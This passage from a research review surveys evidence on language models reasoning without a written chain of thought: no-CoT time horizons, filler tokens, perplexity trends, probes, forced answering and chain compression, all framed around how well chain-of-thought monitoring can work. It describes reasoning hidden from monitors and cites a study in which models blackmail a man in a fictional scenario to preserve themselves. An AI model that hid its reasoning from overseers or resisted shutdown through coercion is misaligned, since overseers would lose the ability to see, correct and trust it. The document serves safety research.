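Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its accuracy was 19.5 percentage points higher on average. Estimating a time horizon from these results is much harder, because Astra scored 98% or more on ten benchmarks and the suite has few tasks long enough to make it fail. A fit to only the single-token tasks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours and a slope, b, of just 0.276. A curve that shallow implies that Astra would solve about 35% of tasks that take people 25 hours, which is hard to believe.

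The post's solution was to add ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assume that Astra would fail every task. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Removing the benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly varied gave 9 minutes instead, which is probably too low because it excludes the tasks that are easiest for Astra. Overall, the post concludes that the horizon is probably around 15 to 40 minutes.

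A commenter objected that nothing in the data justifies the zeros. Judging by its success rates on shorter tasks, Astra might well solve half of those that take two to four hours. The commenter preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined time horizon, but that if it had one, it would be above 8 minutes. That seems right. Even the comparison with GPT-5.5 is shaky on the horizons alone, because GPT-5.5's interval contains all of Astra's. The benchmark scores are much better evidence that something changed.

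Horizons also vary widely between benchmarks. Astra's is about 15 seconds on KenKen, a minute and a half on sudoku, 24 minutes on competition mathematics and two and a half hours on judging an agent's actions for signs of sabotage. The low figures for number puzzles are consistent with depth being the constraint, since solving them usually takes a long series of deductions and sometimes backtracking. Horizons are also shorter when higher reliability is required. With the hypothetical benchmarks included, Astra's horizon for solving 80% of tasks was only a minute and a half.

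The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a similar jump in mathematics and published its results on December 2, 2026, in Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). The figures here come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested earlier. Both figures are estimates of problem difficulty. An earlier AISI estimate for Astra, also based only on mathematics, was 30 minutes.

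A model may not need all the steps a student takes to solve a forty-minute problem. A student spends much of that time on arithmetic that a network can do in parallel, or on hunting for a trick that the model may recognize at once from similar problems. The model may even have seen the problem itself and remember the answer, since competition problems circulate online with their solutions. Such contamination would inflate the horizon on mathematics, but it is a less likely explanation for Astra's gains on tasks such as chains of lookups, where there is little to remember.

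### Chains of lookups

Multi-hop tests, in which each step needs the result of the one before, are a more direct way to look for serial reasoning without text. A model might have to find that Anna's key opens box 7, that box 7 holds the key to box 3, and so on, then name the last box immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. GPT-5.5 got 63% right on the same benchmark.

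This doesn't conflict with Tomlinson and colleagues' result on chains of pointers, which leaves open how many links a model can follow per token. It is less clear how many layers ten links require. If the model follows them one at a time, it has to finish each lookup in a lower layer than the next, so ten would use up a fair part of the network. But it could also merge neighbouring links, as with the cups, in which case four rounds would be enough. The score alone doesn't show which method Astra used, and because Astra made no mistakes, it doesn't show Astra's limit either.

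### Filler tokens

A model may be able to work out more before it answers if it processes some irrelevant text first. Each extra token adds a column of activations that later positions can use. This lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't make the network deeper, so in theory it should help with problems that split into many independent parts and help much less with long chains of dependent steps.

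Early results suggested that models could use filler tokens for extra computation only if they had learned to. In experiments by Wei and colleagues (2022), models did about as well with a row of dots in place of reasoning as with nothing. Pfau and colleagues (2024) found that filler helped transformers on parallel tasks, such as checking whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, but only after specific training with filler tokens. Greenblatt (2025) reported that recent frontier models benefited from filler without such training.

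Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on 13 models. The three tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations, and counting how many variables a piece of code assigns. Before each answer they inserted one of 17 types of filler, including digits of pi, Fibonacci numbers, and lists of animals or colours. The filler was the same for every question, so it couldn't contain information about the answer. They also started the model's reply with "Answer:" to prevent it from reasoning in writing.

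Many of the models improved, by up to 13 percentage points, but the effect varied oddly with the task and the prompt. For Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, all 17 types of filler helped with counting variables, but none helped with nested arithmetic. In multiplication, the types that did the most harm with no worked examples in the prompt helped the most with ten, and vice versa. Another Qwen model's accuracy on multiplication fell to nearly 0% when the filler was a list of words, largely because the model stopped using the short answer format and wrote long outputs instead. These results show that filler can do more than supply extra computation.

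Baherwani and colleagues studied Qwen3-235B's activations by comparing two kinds of filler words, animal names, which helped a lot with counting variables, and Fibonacci numbers, which helped only slightly. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Copying the vectors for the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers at any of the first 31 layers recovered over 90% of the difference in performance. Doing the same at layer 70 or above made performance worse, and copying a single position wasn't enough at any depth. In low layers, however, the vector for a filler word is still close to the word's own learned vector, so copying it is almost the same as swapping the words. The early-layer result is therefore weak evidence about where any reasoning takes place.

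Probes give better evidence that the filler positions can hold useful information. From layer 15 onwards, a probe trained on the average activations over the animal names predicted the correct answer better than one trained on activations over the Fibonacci numbers or one trained without filler. The model was therefore accumulating some information about the question while processing unrelated words, although it may not have used that information.

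For multiplication without worked examples, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text, including the question, and the gain remained. The model can't have been working on the problem at those positions, so the filler may instead have changed how attention was distributed when the model answered, or moved the answer to a more favourable position. A gain from filler therefore doesn't prove hidden reasoning, despite the paper's title.

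Training didn't strengthen the effect either. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences for some filler tokens over others, but neither that nor supervised training produced a benefit that persisted in tests after training.

Astra's results make a stronger case. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the filler was just the numbers from 1 to N, placed after the question. Astra started from 77% in competition mathematics without filler:

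| Numbers added | Change in accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | +2.1 |
| 50 | +6.5 |
| 100 | +9.5 |
| 500 | +12.4 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 |

The software recorded no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the 71,000 responses across these tests. A steady rise that flattens out is roughly what we would expect if Astra used the extra positions for parallel work until depth became the bottleneck. The rise is harder to explain if Astra merely remembers the answers, since counting to 500 shouldn't make them much easier to remember. But nobody appears to have repeated the blocking experiment on Astra, and only OpenAI could, because the weights aren't public. On a different benchmark, a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, ten filler tokens reduced Astra's accuracy by 14 points.

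### Perplexity and architecture

Why did no-CoT capability jump in 2026? OpenAI has published evidence that part of the answer lies in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of an enormous amount of text. The result is called the base model. The usual measure of how well it predicts is perplexity:

loss = −(1/N) × sum over i of ln p(token i | all tokens before it)

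perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, meaning that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress.

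*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues (2026), found that models with lower base-model perplexity are better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. The researchers stress that it is an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor.

The link with perplexity is what we should expect, because human writing often gives results without the working. After "1071 = 2 × 462 +", a base model that can't do the subtraction might give 147 a probability of 1 in 100, while one that can do it internally might give it 1 in 2. That reduces the loss on this token by ln 50, or about 3.9. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for doing in one pass what the writer did in several steps. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought rewards it for working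 through the steps in text instead, but by then the base model can already do the calculation in one pass.

Base models have recently been improving much faster. OpenAI published the log-perplexity (the loss in the formula) of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling 14%. These numbers may look small because they are averages over all tokens, most of which are probably easy to predict and require no calculation. An improvement limited to the few tokens that do require calculation would barely change the average.

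Many other things change between model generations, so perplexity may partly be a proxy for more layers or better data. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with no-CoT capability, and adds that architecture can increase that capability further. It cites a press report that Astra loops some of its layers. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth having contributed to Astra's fall in monitorability, but regards the cause as unclear.

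Forecasts depend heavily on whether looped layers or lower perplexity was responsible. A developer can decide not to loop its layers, and outsiders could check that from the design before training begins. If lower perplexity was mostly responsible, models will get better at reasoning without text even if every developer keeps the standard architecture, because avoiding lower perplexity would mean giving up better base models. Separating the two effects would require no-CoT time horizons for several models that share an architecture but differ in perplexity. draganover urges all frontier developers to publish how no-CoT time horizon relates to perplexity in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

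## What do a model's internal states show while it reasons in text?

Researchers have to examine a model's activations to learn how it reaches its answers and whether it works the same way when it can write out its reasoning. Test scores like GPT-6 Astra's can't show either. Examining activations requires the model's weights, so almost all of this work is done on open models or by developers studying their own.

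Finding a piece of information in the activations is much easier than showing that the model uses it. In the Euclid's method example, one of the model's vectors may contain 924 even if no later layer uses it.

### Tools for looking inside a model

The simplest tool is the logit lens. It takes the matrix that normally turns the top layer's vector into token scores and applies it to a lower layer's vector, which shows roughly what the model would write if the remaining layers did nothing. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) uses it to track the rank of the correct answer through the layers of three reasoning models. The rank changed similarly from layer to layer in all eleven languages tested. The lens can reveal information stored in a form close to the model's output, but it can miss information stored in other forms, and it doesn't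 show whether later layers use the information it reveals.

Experimenters can train a probe, which is a small classifier, to detect anything they have labels for in a model's activations. To test whether the activations contain the final answer, they collect activations from many chains of thought and train the probe to predict each chain's final answer. If the probe succeeds on new chains, the information was present. A large probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations, so careful experimenters also train one on random labels and check that it fails. Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

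Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its internal states, but a successful patch still raises the question of what the model uses it for. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, applied the method to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, as it wrote out its reasoning on puzzles with several candidate answers. They took the layer-20 vector from just before the model named one candidate and replaced it with the vector from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, about the same rate as with no swap. So the vector controlled which candidate the model named next but, as far as this exploratory test can tell, had little effect on its final answer.

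Circuit tracing tries to map a series of causes at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable stand-in for the model's feed-forward blocks, built from 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is active only occasionally, often in response to a recognizable concept such as Texas. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output. They then removed the minor features and grouped the rest into a diagram.

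The diagram by itself is only a hypothesis about the real model, because the stand-in is imperfect and the method takes the attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suppressed or activated the features in Claude itself and checked whether its output changed as predicted, which would be evidence that the model uses those features. They say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

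### Unwritten steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude writes "Austin". The diagram suggests that it does this in two steps: features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce Austin. Claude could also have memorized the phrase, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then wrote "Sacramento". One would need this kind of evidence for the 924. The diagram also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a more direct route exists alongside the two-step one.

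When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths in parallel. One estimates the size of the result, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other handles only the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "ends in 5". Only 95 fits both results. When asked afterwards how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Claude presumably learned this explanation from people's writing, separately from learning to add. The mismatch doesn't show that a chain of thought is equally inaccurate, because Claude wrote the explanation after the answer, so the answer can't have depended on it.

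The same last-digit feature is active in a table of astronomical measurements. One measurement began at minute 6, earlier ones had taken 38 to 39 minutes, and the next token was the end time, minute 45. Nobody asked the model to add, but adding the start time and the expected duration helps predict that token. This is an example of how pretraining on ordinary text rewards calculations that the writer left out.

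Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the wording in the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". They also injected a planned word, "rabbit" or "green", into 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with it in 70% of cases. So a model that writes one token at a time can choose the last word of a line before writing the rest. It can also have two candidates available at once and use the second if the first is suppressed, which is close to the claim that models carry several possibilities forward. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

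In one last case, Claude had to write out its steps for a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate. The prompt mentioned that a person had worked out the final result as 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made 0.8 less likely. When the problem required the square root of 0.64 instead, Claude did calculate it, and suggesting a different result did not change the value it reached.

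Claude 3.5 Haiku is not a reasoning model, and each of these computations fits into one or a few passes. They show that a model can take several steps without writing them down, but not how much of a reasoning model's work happens this way when it has thousands of tokens to write in.

### How early can the answer be decoded?

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call performative reasoning, in which a model has settled on an answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. They mainly studied DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights, and the 120-billion-weight version of gpt-oss. Both models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and from GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test.

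The researchers cut each chain at many points and tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways. First, a probe read the activations up to the cut. Second, they ended the reasoning at the cut and made the model pick an option immediately, a method called forced answering. Third, Gemini 2.5 Flash read only the text up to the cut and had to name the option the model would choose or reply that the choice was unclear.

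A probe that looked at one position at a time was right 32% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains, barely above chance. A probe that used attention to combine all positions so far averaged 88% accuracy over the whole chain, compared with 28% when trained on random labels. The answer is apparently easy to read at some positions and absent from others.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering did well from the very start of the chain, and the best probes beat chance even before the model had finished reading the question. The reader caught up only later. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the course of the chain. A difference near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model arrived at it:

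| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1 but only about a factor of two for gpt-oss, so gpt-oss's reasoning on hard questions also looks partly performative. Forced answering, which requires no training, gave the same pattern as the probe. This supports the probe's results, which are less certain on their own because the researchers trained it on MMLU and then used it on GPQA, where its average accuracy was much lower.

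Two of DeepSeek-R1's chains illustrate the difference. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. From the first step onward, the probe gave the final answer a probability above 90%. The other question was what a line of Python 3 prints. The probe at first gave the highest probability to the answer that would be right in Python 2, and that probability rose as the model considered each option. At step 38 the model wrote about a difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

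More generally, expressions of doubt seem to reflect uncertainty inside the model. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. These chains had 0.020 backtracks, reconsiderations and sudden realizations per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. Within a chain, however, the timing is inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations on MMLU tended to follow shifts in the probe's output, but the pattern was absent or reversed in other combinations of model and test, and it changed with the size of the window the researchers examined.

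The gap between the probe and the reader probably overstates how much an observer would miss. The reader had instructions not to solve the question and to reply that it couldn't tell rather than guess too early. Anyone who knows what "New World Order" means could have predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice without reading any of its reasoning. The text didn't show that the model had settled on an answer, and that omission matters more when the observer doesn't know the right answer or when the choice reflects the model's preferences.

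How hard a question is also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. With the smallest, which has 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. The larger the model, the earlier the probe could read its answer. GPT-6 Astra gets most GPQA Diamond questions right without writing out any reasoning, so its chains on that test would probably look much more like DeepSeek-R1's on MMLU, the easy test.

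### Answers that arrive before the text is complete

With multiple-choice questions, a model can lean towards an option without having worked anything out. A number is harder to guess. Liu and colleagues tested smaller relatives of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on school mathematics and on competition problems from the AIME, in eleven languages. They kept the first 10% of a chain, then 20% and so on, and asked for the answer each time (in steps of 5% for the AIME). Let a(r) be the share of problems the model solves within a set number of attempts when it sees a fraction r of its own reasoning. Let g(r) be the share of those solved problems in which the answer already appears in the visible text. Then:

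latent reasoning score = integral from r = 0 to 1 of a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr

The score is high if the model can give the right answer well before writing it. In English, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 on school problems and 0.06 on competition problems. In Swahili, it scored 0.30 on school problems and zero on competition problems. With no reasoning, it solved roughly a fifth of the school problems on the first attempt in English, French and Chinese.

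Some of the correct answers given without reasoning come from memory. For problems the model had solved this way, the researchers changed one number so that the old answer should no longer be right. In English, the largest model still produced the old answer at least once in ten attempts for 32% of these problems. That figure is an upper limit, since about a tenth of the edits didn't change the answer. When the researchers instead reworded problems without changing their meaning, the model got 81% right, which memorized wording can't explain.

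Liu and colleagues also found a model that often wrote its early answers in its reasoning. Nemotron-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did better than the other models with partial reasoning but scored only 0.11 on English school problems, because it often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its steps and then kept going. Early answers therefore depend on both what a model can do internally and how soon its training leads it to write the result.

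Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning chains after every sentence and forced the model to answer. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA, keeping only questions the model got wrong without reasoning. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence rather than building gradually. In 3,119 of gpt-oss-20b's mathematics chains, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call this jump the commitment boundary. It came after 13 to 23% of the tokens for one of Google's Gemma models, and after 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. From then on, the forced answer matched the final answer and confidence changed little, though gpt-oss-20b's chains often still contained hedging and rechecking.

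Researchers can also use probes to predict whether an intermediate answer is correct or likely to remain unchanged. Wang cites work that used hidden states to predict correctness and stop reasoning chains early with little or no loss of accuracy, but considers results based on probes alone only suggestive. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to classify whether the model had no answer yet, a temporary answer or its final answer. After training on one set of gpt-oss-20b's mathematics chains, the probe detected the boundary within two sentences in 92% of new chains from that set and in 69 to 97% of chains on the other three tests.

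### Is the rest of the text for show?

It is tempting to conclude that once the answer can be decoded, the remaining text is theatre. There are at least three other explanations.

The probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the answer, such as the name the model is about to write. When a model considers several candidates in its reasoning, it names them, and its activations just before each name must contain the information needed to write it. Han and colleagues trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would mention and another to predict its final answer, using the same positions in Qwen3.5-4B's puzzle reasoning. When the model was about to mention a wrong candidate for the first time, the first probe was right 97% of the time and the second 22%, close to the 19% expected from guessing. The final answer became readable only shortly before the model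 wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens ahead to 86% one token ahead.

But this doesn't explain away the findings of *Reasoning Theater*. Han and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, using MMLU questions and the type of probe that Boppana and colleagues had used. The final answer was much easier to read from the model's internal states than the next option the chain would mention, and it was readable even before the chain had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe's output matched the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12%, so the probe wasn't solving the questions itself. Han and colleagues can't tell why the two experiments gave different results, because they changed the model, task, positions and probe at once, and a later attempt to separate these factors failed.

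Another possibility is that the model has a real preference that could still change. The Python question is an example, and Scalena and colleagues found many more. In a good share of gpt-oss-20b's mathematics chains, the model became fairly confident in one or more wrong answers and later dropped them. Those chains were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read the carries in arithmetic problems with similar accuracy in two versions of a model. But the answer the models would have given if asked directly changed a lot as the chain went on, and it usually became reliably correct only near the end, so information can be readable long before the model can reliably use it to answer.

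The model may also be checking a guess. If someone adds up a bill correctly and then adds it up again, the total stays the same, but the second pass would have changed it if the first had been wrong. Forced answering can't distinguish a check that confirms the answer from reasoning written only for show. The commitment boundary has a related weakness because it is identified from finished chains. If a check had overturned the answer, the boundary would probably have come later, and the check would have counted as meaningful reasoning.

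A better test is to tamper with the text and see whether the model reacts. Scalena and colleagues changed a fraction of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on the AIME, either before the boundary or after it, and then asked for the answer. This is how often the answer stayed the same:

| Numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

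The researchers take this as evidence that the later text has little or no influence. It clearly matters less than the earlier text, although the comparison is uneven because the model still had the intact earlier working when they altered the later text. But more than a quarter of the answers changed when they made half of the later numbers wrong, so the later text has some effect. The researchers also warn against treating it as useless, since it may adjust the model's confidence or help it with follow-up questions.

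Stopping early also lowers accuracy. When the probe decided when to stop gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, one setting saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy. A setting that stopped later saved 26% and kept 98%. On DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues stopped at 95% confidence on MMLU, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Most of the discarded text made no difference to the answer, but a small part did, and nobody can tell in advance which part.

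The best evidence that models decide first and reason afterwards comes from a simpler kind of choice, whether to call an external tool such as a search engine. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a simple probe of reasoning models' activations could predict this decision with high confidence, in some cases before the first reasoning token. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found reversed the decision in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. These reversals show that the early signal has some influence, though the low end of the range suggests that it is far from decisive in some cases. Choosing whether to use a tool also requires much less reasoning than solving a competition problem.

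### Which sentences change the answer?

Forced answering has a blind spot. Suppose a chain decides in its tenth sentence to solve a problem by factoring and completes the calculation in its sixtieth. If the model has to answer after the tenth sentence, it is still stuck, so the decision appears to have achieved nothing. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by letting the model finish. They generate 100 continuations from the point just before a sentence S and 100 from just after it. From the first group, they keep those in which the model replaced S with a sentence of a different meaning. Then they compare the final answers:

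importance(S) = sum over answers a of p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)]

Here p is the probability of each answer when something else replaces S, and q is its probability when S stays. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the sentence makes no difference to these probabilities. If there are only two possible answers and a sentence raises the chance of the right one from 50% to 80%, its importance is about 0.22.

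The researchers applied resampling to a 14-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, using ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75% of the time. Forced answering had made calculations look like the most important sentences. With resampling, the most important were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt and turned back. Calculations mattered less because, once the model had chosen a plan, it usually did the same calculation anyway.

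One of the problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first calculates 20, using the rule that each hexadecimal digit takes four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. On problems like this, a sentence that makes the model reconsider helps more than another correct multiplication. Bogdan and colleagues excluded everything after the point where over 98% of continuations gave the same answer, so their results don't cover the long final stretches of reasoning that other researchers call performative.

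Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Thought Branches* that inserting handwritten sentences into a chain of thought, the usual way of editing it, can make the text look less important than it is. They used a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to protect themselves. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or pointed to alternatives barely changed the rate of blackmail. When they instead resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the same meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some sentences blackmail disappeared. The handwritten sentences often fit badly with the surrounding text, and the model ignored them or soon overrode them. So if a model's answer stays the same after an error is inserted into its reasoning, that is weak evidence that the model wasn't using the text.

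Deleting a sentence can also mislead, because the model may repeat the idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the chain. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely affected the decision. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, roughly equivalent to moving a 50% chance by two to four percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had more influence. A reader looking for a motive would probably pick out the self-preservation sentences, even though they had the least influence on the decision.

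Written reasoning can even help lead a model to an answer while giving a poor account of why the model chose it. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint about the answer, but that didn't mention the hint. They then gave the opening sentences to the same model without the hint. The more sentences the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, usually with no single sentence responsible for the shift. The hint had affected which facts the model recalled and how often it backtracked, with the word "Wait" appearing 30% less often.

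## Why can written reasoning be shortened, and does it stay readable?

Each token of a chain of thought takes another forward pass, which costs money and keeps the user waiting. If a model can reach the same answer with a fifth of the text, its developer has a strong reason to cut the rest. The cuts may remove only padding, or they may also remove steps that the model still takes in its activations, which would make the text less informative about how the model reached its answer.

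### How developers shorten a chain

The simplest way to shorten written reasoning is to prompt the model to be concise, to use at most 50 words or to write only equations. This works with any model, although models don't always keep to the limit.

Other methods change the model's weights. A developer can take finished chains, delete the tokens that seem to matter least, and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on what remains. Xia and colleagues (2025) taught models to skip reasoning tokens, with a setting for how much to skip. A developer can also fine-tune on chains that were short to begin with, such as concise solutions from another model. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) used a method called stepwise internalization. They started with a model trained on complete chains, then gradually removed the written steps as training continued, so the model had to learn to work without them.

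Reinforcement learning can put a price on every token. A simple version of the reward is:

R = c − λ × L

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of reasoning tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. If λ is 0.0002, then 1,000 extra tokens add a penalty of 0.2, so writing them is worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points.

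What the model learns also depends on how training uses the reward. A common method, which Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, also use, samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each one with the group:

advantage = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. With invented numbers and the same λ, four attempts at one problem might look like this:

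| Attempt | Correct | Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full working | yes | 1,000 | 0.80 | +0.33 |
| Brief working | yes | 400 | 0.92 | +0.63 |
| Equations only | yes | 150 | 0.97 | +0.75 |
| Wrong guess | no | 100 | −0.02 | −1.71 |

All three correct attempts become more likely, especially the shortest. Now suppose the model always solves the problem, so the group contains only the first three attempts. Their advantages become −1.36, +0.33 and +1.03, so training now discourages the attempt with the full working. Because the rewards differ only in length, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out λ. On problems that a model always solves, a tiny length penalty therefore has as much effect as a large one, unless the developer guards against this. The formula also doesn't distinguish between an attempt that leaves out a pleasantry and one that leaves out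 a step.

Some training methods shorten reasoning more gently. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) reward a model for keeping to a length the user specifies, and Lou and colleagues (2025) train models to decide when a chain of thought is worth writing.

### How short can a chain get?

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried 31 prompts on several models and three sets of mathematics problems. None of these were reasoning models in the current sense, but they wrote out steps when asked. Here are some of the results on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, with average output length in tokens:

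| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give only the final answer | 42%, 10 tokens | 48%, 8 | 43%, 20 |
| Think step by step | 81%, 586 | 81%, 324 | 74%, 552 |
| Be concise | 80%, 415 | 78%, 227 | 77%, 443 |
| Use only bullet points | 75%, 185 | 76%, 167 | 70%, 194 |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79%, 222 | 77%, 130 | 63%, 304 |
| Don't use proper grammar | 79%, 189 | 77%, 173 | 68%, 217 |

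Dropping grammar shortened GPT-4o's written reasoning by two thirds and lowered its accuracy by two points. When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against length, the results for almost all the prompts fell on the same curve, whether the model wrote in bullet points, without spaces or in Chinese. They conclude that length matters far more than form, as long as the text is reasonably informative. This conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude better than Llama, which did worse with 304 tokens of equations than with 194 tokens of bullet points.

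For a single question, the relationship looked more like a step than a curve. On one problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right with nearly every prompt that led it to write more than about 53 tokens and wrong with nearly every prompt that led it to write fewer. Only two of the 31 were exceptions. Lee and colleagues call this minimum the question's token complexity, τ:

answer is correct if and only if tokens written ≥ τ

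They estimated τ for each question by choosing the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The cutoffs classified 90 to 97% of the answers correctly, depending on the model and the test. Some of that accuracy is automatic, because they chose each cutoff after seeing the answers, and because a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong fits the rule perfectly, however long the answers are. The rule is still a good summary for questions in between.

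If a model wrote only the fewest tokens it needed for each question it can solve, and nothing for the rest, its average length would be the lowest possible without losing accuracy. For GPT-4o on competition-style math problems (MATH-500), that minimum is 172 tokens, compared with 635 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 505 with an instruction to be concise. Lee and colleagues doubt that any prompt can reach the minimum, because the model would need to know in advance how hard each question is. A method that made GPT-4o estimate its own token budget first did slightly worse than telling it to ignore grammar. Lee and colleagues came close to the minimum by asking for a bare answer, checking it with a perfect verifier, and asking for step-by-step reasoning only if the answer was wrong, but few people have a perfect verifier outside of tests.

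Token complexity also depends on the model. On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku 95%, but Sonnet needed a minimum of 18 tokens per problem on average, while Haiku needed 42. This is what we would expect if the stronger model does more work per token. These counts include the answer, so 18 tokens leave very little room for written reasoning.

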